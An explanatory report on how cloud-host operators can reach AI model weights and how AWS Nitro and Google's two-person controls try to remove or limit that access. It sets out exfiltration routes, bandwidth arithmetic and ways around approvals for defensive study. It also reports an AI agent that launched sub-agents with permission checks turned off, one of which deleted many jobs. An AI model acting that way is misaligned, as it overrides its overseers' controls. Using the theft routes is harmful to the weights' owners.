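# Removing human administrative access to cloud hosts that hold AI model weights

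## What administrators of a cloud host can reach

A trained AI model's weights are the very large set of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has a copy can run the model on their own hardware, without the safeguards its developer built around it. Many companies that train and serve such models rent servers from providers, whose staff install, repair and update the machines. Some of these staff have, or could get, the technical means to read what a customer's server is processing. Providers, AI companies and security researchers disagree about whether a provider can remove this ability from its own staff, and whether doing so is the best way to protect the weights.

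A host is a physical server that runs a customer's work, and the customer is its tenant. An operator is anyone the provider employs or contracts to run, repair or change hosts. Operator access is any way an operator could read or alter a tenant's data on a host.

The research organisation RAND (2024) singled out weights for protection because they are the product of the data, algorithms and computing power that make a leading model expensive. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights.

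An owner who rents servers cannot protect the weights alone. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a critique of the AI company Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), starts from the premise that an AI company's weights are no more secure than its compute providers. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the cybersecurity blog rud.is, Anthropic expects this problem to grow as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security maturity varies.

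### From the building to the GPU

Google protects its data centre floors with biometric identification, metal detectors, cameras, vehicle barriers and laser-based intrusion detection. Where it puts servers in other companies' buildings, it adds its own checks to the landlord's. These measures keep strangers out but do little to stop someone who works on the floor, so Google also plans for attackers with legitimate access. In a conventional data centre, servers sit in open rows of racks, where such a person can reach removable storage and USB ports.

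The server's main board holds a second, much smaller computer, the baseboard management controller (BMC). CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes BMCs as trusted components that work separately from the operating system and allow remote control even when the machine is shut down. Administrators of GPU servers such as NVIDIA's DGX H100 rely on them. According to NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure*, a BMC reports temperature, power draw and fan speed, and lets an administrator take over the keyboard and screen remotely, install firmware and control how the machine starts.

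Some hosts also have a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, which the provider can control separately from the host. CoreWeave, a GPU cloud (a provider that specialises in renting out AI accelerators), describes the DPU as a "computer-in-front-of-a-computer", fully isolated from the host's own processor. CoreWeave's Nimbus software runs on the DPU, where it isolates tenants from one another, routes their internet traffic and helps to manage each server from installation to repair. A tenant can therefore have full control of the host's operating system but no control over the card that its traffic leaves through.

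The firmware, which sits below the operating system, is the code on the board's chips that starts the machine. Secure Boot, a check at this stage, is meant to let only approved software load.

What administrators can reach also depends on whether the tenant rents virtual machines or a whole server. Tenants usually rent one or more virtual machines, and the provider runs a hypervisor, the software that divides the host into these machines and keeps them apart. Whoever controls the hypervisor has more privilege than any tenant on the host. Without special hardware protection, according to Cohere's *Security Model*, the provider that supplies the hypervisor "can read anything in host memory". A bare-metal tenant rents the whole server, with no hypervisor between the tenant and the hardware. CoreWeave, for example, runs its Kubernetes service without virtual machines and uses the DPU to separate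 tenants. This removes one way for an operator to see into a tenant's workload, but the BMC, the DPU and the firmware remain.

The operating system manages the processor, disks and main memory, so a person with root access (full control of the operating system) can normally read every file and the memory of every running program. The GPUs do the model's arithmetic and have their own memory, which their debugging features can also expose. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the AI security firm Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, mentions memory dumps as one way to get protected data out of an accelerator such as a GPU.

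### Where the weights are

When nobody is running the model, its weights sit in storage. CoreWeave sells an object store for training data, checkpoints and weights, and speeds up access with a cache spread over the solid-state drives of the tenant's own hosts, so copies can end up outside the store. Google encrypts stored data by default before writing it to disk, using keys that Google owns and manages, though customers can manage their own keys. This encryption protects the data from someone who steals a drive, but not from someone who can get the running system to return the file, because the system decrypts it for any reader it treats as authorised.

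Weights also move from storage to hosts, between hosts, and from the main processor to the GPUs. Google encrypts traffic between workloads on its infrastructure but exempts some high-performance workloads whose traffic stays within the physical security of the data centre. Large AI jobs also rely on remote direct memory access, which moves data between the memories of two computers without involving the operating system or the processor. A variant does the same for GPU memory. The operating system's logs may therefore contain no record of such a transfer.

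Weights are normally unencrypted while a model runs, because the hardware needs their actual values to multiply them by the model's inputs. Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged that homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, was still too immature in mid-2025 for the scale and speed that AI models require. The unencrypted weights are held in GPU memory and often pass through the host's main memory on the way there, which is why Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* warns that protecting the main processor alone is not enough. The largest models may run across several hosts at once, which helps the owner because the memory of any one host then holds only part of the weights.

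### Five access paths

The simplest path is *login*, where an operator opens a session on the host, as an engineer would to investigate a fault. With root access, the operator can reach files, memory and running programs, install tools, copy data, and perhaps alter the local logs that record these actions.

An *administrative interface* limits administrators to a fixed set of commands instead of giving them an unrestricted session. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, typical interfaces let administrators shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a cloud service, including its security policy. How much an interface exposes depends on its commands. A restart command reveals nothing, while a command that duplicates a running virtual machine may also duplicate the weights in its memory. Google gives its engineers limited interfaces that let them debug without seeing sensitive data.

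*Software deployment* can let an operator run code on hosts without connecting to them individually. Providers regularly update hypervisors, drivers and monitoring programs, and an operator who can insert code into an update can run it on every host that installs the update. CoreWeave also installs what it calls managed components in the tenant's own cluster, and its automation reverts any changes the tenant makes to them. The data that hostile code could read would depend on the privileges of the component that carried it.

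*Hardware management through the BMC* operates below the operating system and any monitoring software the tenant has installed. The US National Security Agency warned in joint guidance with CISA that attackers who control a BMC can disable Secure Boot and manipulate data on attached storage. An official quoted by NSA (2023) said they can "remotely control a critical server while bypassing traditional security tools". NVIDIA's security team confirmed the general risk on widely used BMC firmware by going from control of the BMC to control of the host's operating system. A restart clears the host's memory, so an operator using this path may gain less from the weights loaded at that moment than from controlling the software into which the tenant next loads them.

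*Physical access* means opening the rack, pulling a drive or attaching a device. RAND cites a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of the machine it is plugged into. Google's countermeasures include disabled ports, locked rack enclosures with alarms, and workloads that wipe their sensitive data when sensors detect tampering. Physical access is a poor way to spy on a whole fleet because the attacker has to work on one machine at a time, in view of cameras, but one machine with the right drive may be enough to steal a copy of the weights.

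An operator can combine these forms of access. Control of the BMC can lead to a login, and a deployed update can create a new account. As RAND warns of attacks in general, strong defences against one category do not make up for gaps in another.

### Who might use them

Google defines insider risk as the potential for a current or former employee, contractor or business partner to misuse authorised access. This definition covers several very different situations but leaves out one that is equally important.

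A malicious insider chooses to act, whether out of a grudge, for money or from conviction. RAND's catalogue of attacks includes candidate placement, in which someone takes the job in order to steal. It rightly lists bribery and extortion separately, because an operator who gives in to a threat against their family may have had a clean record for ten years, and no hiring check would have found anything.

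The provider's systems cannot easily distinguish an outsider using stolen staff credentials from a real member of staff. Attackers can phish for any operator account that gives access to a host, so the number of these accounts matters even if all staff are honest. RAND similarly observes of AI companies' own staff that measures that reduce the risk from insiders also reduce the risk from attackers who impersonate them.

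Administrators can also cause harm by mistake, by running a wrong command or by misconfiguring a permission so that the weights are open to people who should not see them. Software agents now make such mistakes too. In a case that rud.is recounts from Anthropic's risk report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes that agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but cannot confirm this because no monitoring covered the session. The cluster's user was at fault, not a cloud operator, and no weights were lost, but an operator who delegates work to an agent with the same privileges runs the same risk.

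The security standard in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) classifies insiders by access rather than motive. A "basic" insider has no access to systems that process weights, while a "sophisticated" insider has standing access or can request temporary access. Under these definitions, a cloud provider's operator with root access to a host that holds weights would be a sophisticated insider, regardless of skill. The standard treats sophisticated insiders as out of scope.

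### What the size of the weights buys

Model weights are far larger than a password, so a defender can slow their theft by limiting a host's outbound bandwidth. Pattern Labs and Anthropic estimate that the largest models of mid-2025 had between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it takes about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and about 18.5 days at 10 megabits per second.

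A 27-minute transfer would fit within an ordinary repair job, while one lasting 18 days gives a security team many chances to notice the steady flow of data to an unauthorised destination and stop it. A limit of 10 megabits per second need not restrict a text service. At roughly four bytes of text per token (the word fragments that language models produce), it allows about 300,000 tokens per second before network overhead. Images, video, backups and transfers of weights to another data centre need far more bandwidth, and each needs an exception that a thief might use.

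In May 2025 Anthropic described preliminary limits of this kind on traffic leaving the environments that hold its weights. It expected to lower them over time until even an attacker who had compromised much else would find it very difficult to steal the weights before being detected. It still listed the limits among its controls in August 2026. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought rate limits were extremely useful and did little harm to legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and did serious harm to it.

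A bandwidth limit slows operators this much only under certain conditions. It has to apply to the total across all hosts, since a hundred hosts that each leak 10 megabits per second could together send out the weights in under four and a half hours. Storing the weights at half a byte per parameter halves every transfer time. A limit that the tenant sets inside the host does not bind a person who controls the DPU or the network beyond it. A network limit also does not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a 2-terabyte drive, which fits in a pocket.

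Traffic limits slow a thief down but leave operator access unchanged, and positions differ on how to handle that access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point to Amazon's Nitro System as a design meant to prevent it entirely. Google's two-person rule requires an engineer to get a colleague's approval for sensitive operations. GPU clouds that rent out whole machines usually keep control of the hardware management layer because they have to repair the machines. Advocates of confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data encrypted or isolated while in use, would let operators keep their access but prevent them from using it to read the weights.

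## AWS's case for designing operator access out of the host

Amazon Web Services (AWS) takes the most absolute of these positions. Its Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) rents out servers, either whole or divided into virtual machines, and AWS calls each rented machine an instance. AWS claims there is "no mechanism for any system or person" to log in to the hosts that run these instances, to read an instance's memory, or to read its data on encrypted disks. Liguori adds in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the hosts have no equivalent of a root user. Wilson (2026), an AWS vice president, repeated AWS's claim in a June conference talk, *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, and extended it to AI accelerators.

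A rule against reading tenants' data works only as long as people obey it or software enforces it. AWS argues that it has removed the ability to read the data, so nobody has to be trusted with it. If that is right, an operator who is bribed or threatened cannot hand over the weights, because none of the few commands available to the operator will return them. An attacker who phishes the operator's credentials gets only the same commands. AWS overstates the benefit when it also credits the design with "eliminating the possibility of human error", since engineers can still write bugs or restart the wrong machine, though without a session on the host they cannot leak the weights through one.

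### Hardware that leaves nothing to log in to

AWS's older hosts ran a privileged management system, called Dom0, on the same processor as the tenants' virtual machines. Dom0 had access to the hardware and its drivers, and an administrator would normally log in to a system of this kind. AWS's *The Nitro System journey* describes how engineers moved Dom0's jobs one by one onto separate processors, until in 2017 they released a type of instance that didn't need Dom0. According to AWS (2024), the resulting Nitro System underlies every EC2 instance launched since the beginning of 2018.

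The Nitro Cards, one of Nitro's three parts, are AWS's version of the DPU. They handle storage, networking and management separately from the main board, where the tenant's work runs. One card, the Nitro Controller, is the only gateway between the server and AWS's management services, so any command from an operator has to pass through it.

The second part, the Nitro Security Chip, sits on the main board and protects its firmware. AWS says the chip blocks all writes to the board's non-volatile storage in hardware, so software on the main processor cannot replace the firmware. The chip also sits between the BMC and the main processor, and the Nitro Controller can use it to block the connection between them. When the server starts, the chip holds the BMC and the main processor in reset until the Controller has checked their firmware. Many servers still have a BMC, but AWS has put it behind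 the Controller, to which it has a private connection.

The third part is the hypervisor. AWS's *The components of the Nitro System* describes a program that starts and stops virtual machines, assigns them memory, processor cores and devices, and does little else. It has no shell (the program in which an administrator types commands), no network stack and no general-purpose file system. An attacker who got in through a bug would therefore have no tools to use there and no route to the network.

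A tenant can also rent a Nitro host as bare metal. The Controller then manages the board through its link to the BMC and through the Security Chip. Renting out whole machines therefore does not by itself require a GPU cloud to give its staff access to them.

### What replaces the shell

Operators still maintain the machines through a limited set of administrative interfaces, and AWS says none of these can return customer data. The interfaces include commands to launch and terminate instances and to collect operational measurements. AWS's management services send these commands to the Controller, and each service may use only the commands it needs. The Controller authenticates, authorizes and logs every call.

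*Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023) is a design review that AWS commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. Redford and Kuan add that an operator's permission is a token that expires quickly, and that quotas cap how many machines an operator can affect in a given period. A malicious operator could still do damage by shutting instances down, but Redford and Kuan compare the likely scale to a small hardware failure.

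Even on a host with no shell, an attacker might be able to run code if a malformed command could corrupt the Controller's memory. AWS says it has proved mathematically that the code that parses incoming commands is free of memory-safety errors, whatever arrives over the network. The proof rules out one important class of bug in one component, but it does not show that the commands themselves are harmless, which depends on how AWS wrote them.

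Nitro's management components also never start a connection, as AWS's *Passive communications design* describes. The hypervisor waits for commands from the Controller on a private channel, and the Controller waits for commands from the management services. Even logs and performance figures leave the host only when a management service collects them. No component has a legitimate reason to open an outbound connection, so an attempt points to a bug or a break-in, and EC2 raises an alarm.

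This rule blocks an obvious way to steal weights, because hostile code in the hypervisor could not simply connect to an outside server and send them. However, the rule covers only the management side. The tenant's own traffic still leaves through a Nitro Card, and a thief who controlled that card's firmware might be able to hide weights in that traffic.

Staff at many companies log in to servers to patch them, and Nitro removes this reason for access too. AWS replaces the running hypervisor while tenants' instances continue to run, and it updates the firmware on the cards with signed packages. Both kinds of update have almost no effect on performance, and tenants do not have to stop long training runs for a security fix.

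AWS acknowledges that the design makes some subtle faults hard to diagnose, because its engineers cannot look inside the affected machine. In these cases, which AWS calls rare, the engineers work with the customer to reproduce the fault on separate debugging hardware outside production. Redford and Kuan list emergency procedures that bypass security among the things the design forbids, though many providers would keep emergency access for such cases. AWS accepts the inconvenience and says it must therefore test its systems more thoroughly before release.

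### Attaching an encrypted disk

AWS's whitepaper on Nitro uses an example to show how the parts fit together. In the example, a tenant wants to attach an encrypted volume to a running instance. The volume is a virtual disk stored on AWS's separate storage servers, and it could hold a model's weights.

A data key encrypts the contents of the volume, and a second key encrypts the data key. The second key stays inside AWS's Key Management Service (KMS), so AWS stores only an encrypted copy of the data key alongside the volume. AWS's *Putting the pieces together* gives the sequence that follows. It does not specify what an operator could see at every stage, but most of this can be inferred from the design.

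1. The tenant sends a request to attach the volume, and AWS checks the tenant's identity and permissions. An operator of the management services could presumably see which tenant, instance and volume are involved, and when. The request contains none of the volume's data.

2. The management services reserve a connection on the host's storage card. They also look up the storage servers that hold the volume and fetch the encrypted data key. An operator with access to this information would know where the data is and could perhaps copy it, but both the data and the key would be unreadable.

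3. The services send the encrypted data key to KMS. KMS decrypts it only if the tenant who made the request also has permission to use the second key, and only on cryptographic evidence that the tenant authorised this recently. An operator who had copied the encrypted key in step 2 could not get KMS to open it at a time of the operator's choosing.

4. KMS encrypts the data key again, this time with a public key that belongs to one particular host, and sends it over a connection that is itself encrypted. An operator watching the network would see doubly encrypted data. Only the Nitro Card in that host has the private key that opens the inner layer.

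5. The card decrypts the data key and keeps it in its own volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. No administrative command reads that memory, and the tenant's software cannot read it either.

6. The card presents the volume to the instance as an ordinary disk. It encrypts each block on the way out and decrypts each block on the way in, so the network and the storage servers handle only encrypted data.

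Cryptography protects the weights until the instance reads the file. Before then, an operator who has the encrypted volume, the encrypted key and a recording of the network traffic still has nothing usable. Afterward, the weights are protected from AWS's staff by the absence of any command that reads memory, so a thief would need a change to the software rather than a key.

In step 4, the storage service's management software supplies the public key that KMS uses to encrypt the data key. If an attacker altered that software to send a different public key, KMS might encrypt the data key for a machine the attacker controlled. AWS describes the public key as the identity of a production host, but its account of this step does not explain how KMS confirms that the key belongs to one. The attacker would still have to wait for the tenant to attach the volume, because KMS needs the tenant's recent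 authorisation.

If a suspicious tenant disables the key in KMS, AWS notes that this has no immediate effect on an attached volume, because the card already holds the data key and keeps using it. Detaching the volume removes the data key from the card, and with the KMS key disabled, any later attempt to attach the volume fails. A tenant can also encrypt the files within the instance's operating system, so that the card handles only data that is already encrypted. Neither measure changes what is in the instance's memory while a model runs.

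### GPUs, Trainium and Mantle

An AI company that runs its models on accelerators needs protection that extends beyond the main processor's memory. In its 2026 description of the service, AWS says its operators also have no mechanism to reach data that customers send to a GPU or a machine-learning accelerator. AWSInsider (2024) reported that the protection covers Amazon's own AI chips, Trainium and Inferentia, as well as instances with NVIDIA GPUs. In *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*, AWS promises that "no one, including anyone at AWS" can access a customer's workloads on the servers with NVIDIA's Blackwell chips.

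The same reasoning applies to accelerator memory as to ordinary memory. The hypervisor assigns the accelerator to the tenant's virtual machine, and because no operator can log in to the host, none can run a debugging tool there to read the accelerator's memory. This extension of the argument is sound, but it adds no second barrier, because if the claim about the host were false, the claim about the accelerator would probably be false too.

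AWS's largest systems also join many instances together. A P6e-GB200 UltraServer connects up to 72 GPUs, which belong to separate instances and exchange data over fast links. Together they have 13.4 terabytes of memory, enough for six copies of the two-trillion-parameter model in the earlier example. In 2024 AWS set a goal of encrypting every externally accessible link between the devices in its AI systems, and AWSInsider reported that the company still planned to extend Nitro's encryption beyond CPUs. AWS's page on the Blackwell servers repeats the claim about operator access but does not mention encryption on the links between GPUs. If those links are unencrypted, the main risk is from someone with physical access to the rack.

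Nitro keeps the people who run EC2 out of a tenant's instance, but the tenant can normally log in to its own instance, and sometimes the tenant is another part of AWS. One such tenant is Amazon Bedrock, a service through which customers pay to use models from Anthropic and other developers. Bedrock runs the models in its own account, so without further measures its engineers could log in to machines that hold other companies' weights.

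AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*, from December 2025, describes how AWS extended Nitro's principle to Mantle, the software that runs the models in Bedrock. Mantle's engineers left out every tool for interactive access, including the remote login program SSH, AWS's own Session Manager and the serial console that EC2 customers can use to reach a broken instance. They administer the service through automation and restricted interfaces. Software updates need a valid signature to be deployed.

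The parts of Mantle that handle weights also use attestation, a signed statement from hardware about which software a machine is running. NitroTPM measures the software that has started on the instance and signs the result, so another system can check it against the approved version. This would expose a machine started with altered software. How much it protects the weights depends on who checks the measurements and what happens when a check fails. AWS does not say in its post whether the company that owns the weights can check them itself.

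AWS says that no operator can sign in to Mantle's machines or access customer data, and its examples of customer data are the prompts that users send and the answers they receive. The promise about data does not explicitly cover model weights, which belong to the model's developer and not to Bedrock's customer. The ban on signing in should protect weights as well, and Wilson says that AI services must keep weights from operators.

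Mantle now covers all of Bedrock. According to AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, both addresses customers use to reach the service run on Mantle, although only one has Mantle in its name. The design therefore applies to some of the most valuable model weights. Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* lists many Claude models on one address and the newest, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, only on the other.

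In its documentation, Anthropic uses "zero operator access" differently, to mean that its own staff have no access to the infrastructure that runs the models. This reassures customers who worry about Anthropic reading their prompts. But it also means that Anthropic, which owns the weights, must rely on AWS to guard a copy on machines that Anthropic cannot inspect from the inside.

### Who writes and ships the host's software

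AWS's statement that no mechanism for operator access exists describes the software its hosts run now. The hypervisor controls how memory is divided, and the Nitro Cards hold the disk encryption keys, so a change to either one's code could expose a tenant's data. An update that added a command for reading memory would create the mechanism that AWS says is absent. Updates in place make such a change harder to notice because they barely interrupt the tenant's instance.

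Liguori's list addresses this path with the claim that hosts run only tested and signed software and that no employee can deploy code "directly onto hosts". The word "directly" matters because AWS's engineers write all of this software, and their code constantly reaches the hosts through an automated pipeline. Whether removing login has removed operator access therefore depends on the pipeline.

AWS's *Change management for the Nitro System* describes in some detail how AWS reviews and releases changes. At least one other team member or stakeholder reviews each change, as does an experienced EC2 engineer from a programme AWS set up for the purpose. Two separate teams also review significant changes for security. Changes then go through automated checks, which AWS says nobody can bypass. Next, a pipeline builds the software and signs it with a private key accessible only through the pipeline,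 which logs every use of the key. A separate system releases the software in waves across AWS's data centres and automatically reverses the release if something behaves abnormally.

On this path, AWS's protection is a form of multi-party authorization, the rule that a second person must approve an action. AWS can then claim only that no one can read the memory without getting a change past at least two colleagues. This is weaker than the claim about login, and different in kind, because it depends on what reviewers notice. A dishonest engineer might succeed without an accomplice by introducing a flaw that looks like an ordinary mistake, if both reviewers and the automated tests miss it.

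Stealing weights this way is still much harder than opening a session. The thief has to write working code for unusual hardware, get it approved, and wait for it to reach the right hosts, and the attempt leaves traces in the code's history and in the signing log. Targeting one AI company would be harder still. Redford and Kuan report that the design does not allow a unique patch or software version on an individual instance, so the hostile code would have to go out to other tenants as well. They also conclude that no malicious employee could inject unauthorised functions into the system. However, they reviewed the design and procedures but not the hypervisor or firmware itself, so their review does not rule out a flaw that had already got through.

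A successful attack of this kind would be worse than a stolen login, because a hostile update could reach every host that holds part of a large model. AWS's design makes theft less likely but concentrates the remaining risk in a system that can change every host it runs.

In its account, AWS does not say who administers that system. Someone has to maintain the build service, set the number of approvals a change needs, and maintain the hardware or software that protects the signing key. AWS does not say how many people can change these things, whether such changes need the same approvals as a hypervisor change, or whether urgent security fixes follow a shorter route. It also does not mention any way for tenants to see a release before it reaches their hosts, or to refuse it.

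AWS has begun to reduce the amount of code that could expose tenants' data. *Nitro Isolation Engine* (Mulligan, 2025) describes a small program of that name that sits beneath the hypervisor and separates it from the memory of tenants' virtual machines. The rest of the hypervisor has to go through the engine's restricted interface and cannot read tenants' data by itself. A malicious change to that code would not be enough to expose the data, so reviewers could concentrate on the engine.

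Saidi says in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that AWS has also verified the engine mathematically, showing among other things that no unauthorised party can read or change a virtual machine's private data. By June 2026 the machine-checked proof ran to 330,000 lines, up from about 260,000 the previous December. At launch it covered the core operations that create, run and shut down a virtual machine, and it assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly. The proof applies to the code that AWS verified, so a tenant still has to trust that the host runs the same code. Saidi says AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs.

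For now, the engine runs only on instances with Graviton5, Amazon's own general-purpose processor. The Blackwell servers that AWS markets for training and running customers' largest models use Intel or NVIDIA processors, so an AI company using those servers still has to trust the whole hypervisor.

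## The case for keeping access but requiring a second person's approval

AWS accepts that some faults take longer to diagnose because its engineers cannot enter a production host. Google chose differently for its own servers. Its site reliability engineers (SREs) need enough power to repair the services they keep running, and Google says that removing all their access "might not be a viable strategy". It tries instead to end unilateral access, which one person can use without anyone else's approval.

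The argument for keeping some human access starts with the limits of automation. In *How Google SREs Modify Production Resources Securely & Safely*, Google SREs Beekley and Bird (2022) explain that engineers have limited time to automate tasks and cannot predict every change an incident will require. Their team still replaces a few credentials by hand because automating this would save perhaps a couple of hours a year.

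### What emergency access is for

Emergencies are a stronger reason to keep human access than routine maintenance is. On 4 October 2021, a command meant to assess spare capacity on the network between Facebook's data centres cut every connection in that network (Facebook, 2021). An audit tool should have blocked the command but failed because of a bug. Facebook's DNS servers, which other computers use to find its services, could no longer reach the data centres and so stopped advertising their own addresses. Engineers lost both their normal access and the separate "out-of-band" backup network, along with many of the internal tools they would have used to investigate.

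Facebook had to send people to the data centres. Recovery took longer because the buildings were hard to get into and the company had chosen hardware that was difficult to modify even with physical access. Facebook still thought that much better security every day was worth a slower recovery from an event it hoped would be rare.

The outage is a good reason to keep a way in that does not depend on the network or the approval software, but a weaker reason to keep access to tenants' data. Facebook's engineers had to find a network fault and restart systems, and nothing in the company's account suggests that they needed to read users' data.

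### Zero Touch Prod and No Persons

Google's programme for reducing human access to production, the systems that serve real users, is called Zero Touch Prod. Under its rule, automation must make each change, software must check it in advance, or an engineer must use an audited emergency mechanism. Engineers often call emergency access "break-glass", after fire alarms.

*Zero Touch Prod*, a conference talk by two Google engineers (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), made the case with a calculation. A healthy on-call rota needs about 14 SREs, so a hundred services give 1,400 people potentially dangerous access. If each has a 0.1% chance of causing a major outage by mistake, the chance that at least one of *n* people does so is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^*n*, or about 1.4% for one team and about 75% for all hundred. The 0.1% is an assumption, and the formula treats mistakes as independent, but careful people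 in large enough numbers will still cause accidents.

Google estimates from a sample of its incident reviews that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or mitigated about 13% of the outages it evaluated. This estimate concerns reliability, and data theft might follow quite a different pattern.

No Persons, or NoPe, is the set of controls that removes people's direct access to production services. Software at Google runs under identities called production roles. A member of a role can read, change or delete the role's data and run code with its authority, so permanent membership gives an engineer a great deal of power that he or she doesn't use most of the time.

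With NoPe, engineers normally work through a safe proxy, a program between them and the target system that runs only a predefined set of commands. A harmless command, such as listing how much memory a service uses, runs immediately. Commands that could damage security or reliability, such as deleting files, need approval from a second authorised person. The proxy can also limit how fast anyone uses it, which would slow a theft of weights. Czapiński and Wolafka say this limit prevents an engineer from scraping user data at scale.

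If no proxy command will do, an engineer who is eligible for a role can ask to join it temporarily. The engineer must give a reason, and another authorised person must approve the request. For sufficiently sensitive services, the reason must refer to an ongoing production emergency. Membership ends automatically, typically in less than a day. Temporary membership is much broader than permission to run one command, because the approver agrees to a period of access without seeing each action in advance. Even an hour would be enough to copy the two-terabyte model from the earlier example at 10 gigabits per second.

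Google monitors and periodically audits these grants to catch abuse and to make future requests unnecessary. If engineers keep asking to join a role for the same task, someone can build a narrow command for it. Beekley and Bird say that after their team began enforcing the policy in 2022, its manual access to production fell by half from the year before. That is one team's count of its own requests, and because the team runs security services, it may have been more willing than most to reduce its access.

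Google does not apply the strictest settings everywhere. It uses them for what it calls foundational services, such as identity management, on which the security of everything else depends. Access grants for these services are so rare that a security team checks every one. Google also lists Cloud SQL, Filestore, Spanner and Borg (the system that assigns its workloads to machines) among the services at the highest level. Its examples do not include the service that rents out machines with accelerators, so an AI company would have to ask Google which level covers its hosts.

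Google last updated this description in June 2024 and warns that its systems may have changed since. On a companion page from February 2025, Google repeats that its staff cannot access customer data unless another person approves the request. But the conditions it lists further down that page include a colleague's approval only where the access tool requires it.

### From a refused login to an approved command

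Suppose a Google SRE tries to open an SSH session on a server to investigate why jobs keep failing there. The server rejects the connection because Google has configured it to accept direct connections only in emergencies.

People who are simply refused access are tempted to look for a way around the rule. *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues at Google, suggests attaching a token to the refusal if the person already has some privileges. The person can use the token to request temporary access, or give it to the security policy team to find out what went wrong. People with no privileges get no explanation, because the details of a refusal could help an attacker work out the policy.

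The SRE now sends the exact diagnostic command to Google's Tool Proxy, which logs the request and looks up the policy for that command. In the sample policy that Google published, members of an administrators' group may ask to run a particular tool, but someone from a group of lead administrators has to approve. Once that person approves, the proxy runs the command and sends back its output and any error messages. The SRE never has a session on the server. Beekley and Bird say that this kind of approval covers one use of one specific command and takes about a minute to get.

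Engineers cannot always know beforehand which commands they will need, so a program on the server accepts arbitrary commands, but only from a proxy that a security team runs. Engineers can run an unusual debugging command once a second person has reviewed it.

For model weights, the danger is in a command's output. A command that restarts a program returns a line or two of text, but one that dumps the program's memory could return the weights, and the proxy would deliver them if the approver had agreed. The protection therefore depends on how well the approver understands the command. For this reason, Barrett and colleagues prefer approvals for small, well-defined actions, where the second person can see exactly what they are authorising.

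The approver also has to be free to refuse. An engineer may not feel comfortable rejecting a request from a manager, or from someone standing over their desk. Barrett and colleagues see little value in a system where nobody can say no. They recommend letting approvers report a suspicious request to a security team afterward, and having someone independent audit all or some of the approvals.

At Google, the approver is usually a teammate. A teammate knows the work and can spot a well-disguised action that an outsider would miss, but may also be a friend who approves out of trust or habit.

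Two-person approval has a different weakness against outsiders who steal accounts. The requester and the approver normally use the same kind of centrally managed workstation, so an attacker who can compromise one may be able to compromise both and approve their own request. Barrett and colleagues propose that the requester also confirm risky operations on a hardened phone. A dishonest employee would still confirm their own operation, so Barrett and colleagues combine the phone with the second person's approval.

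### Code that reaches a host without a login

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes an automatic check that the company relies on when deploying software. Before Borg starts a job, it consults a policy that the service's owners have written, and any change to that policy needs review.

By default the policy has three requirements. The code must come from a specified place in Google's source repository, where most changes need approval from at least one engineer other than the author. Google's build system must have compiled the code in an environment closed off from the people who requested the build, and signed a certificate that ties the program to its source. The job's configuration must have gone through the same review as the code, so that nobody can change a program's behaviour with an unreviewed setting. If a job fails the check, Borg does not start it or issue the certificate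 it would use to identify itself to other services.

The proxies are needed even when code is reviewed. Czapiński and Wolafka point out that an SRE acting alone could still shut down a properly reviewed job, or replace it with an older version that also passed review but has a known security hole.

Developers can get around the check in several ways. In an emergency, a developer can set a flag that lets unreviewed code run, but must give a justification. The system logs the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the team that owns the service and Google's central security team. Google does not mention a second approver for this override, although it says elsewhere that even emergency access to foundational services needs one. A separate process looks at running jobs at least once a day and alerts the owners if one breaks the current policy. A daily check would come too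 late to stop a fast copy of the weights, so stopping one depends largely on how quickly the security team reacts to the first notice.

Google also exempts some work that does not suit human review before deployment, notably iterative development of machine-learning code. It says other controls compensate but does not specify them. The exemption applies to code written by Google's own developers, so it probably matters more for Google's models than for a tenant's.

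### How Google retired SSH, and where it kept it

Google used to administer its machines through SSH. With Borg, most engineers no longer needed to log in to the machines that ran their programs, but shell access remained. Some debugging required it, engineers used it to learn how the layers of the system fit together, and the more elaborate tools might be down in an unforeseen disaster.

Google began with central logging. A new system decided who could use SSH on which machine, and both the machine and a central proxy recorded each attempt. Other software scanned the commands for malicious behaviour. Google did not think this was enough, because detection comes after an attack has happened and attackers can disguise their actions.

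Google then removed most staff's unilateral shell access to production machines, but let the teams that develop hardware and low-level software keep shells on test machines. Teams that had used SSH for a few known commands, or to fetch data in a predictable format, got interfaces that do only those jobs. Google prefers these interfaces to proxies because they are safer and easier to audit. Teams with less predictable needs got the proxy that runs individually approved commands.

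A few teams that work on low-level infrastructure still open shells on production machines to debug the most complex problems, each time with another person's approval. Few people have this access, but they probably work close to the layer where someone could read a tenant's memory. The approver also cannot know what the engineer will type during the session.

Google logs a complete transcript of these sessions. But Barrett and colleagues write that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many session-recording tools, and that even a full transcript may be hard to audit, for instance when the engineer used a program that redraws the whole screen. Transcripts help investigators who already suspect someone, but are a poor way to identify suspects.

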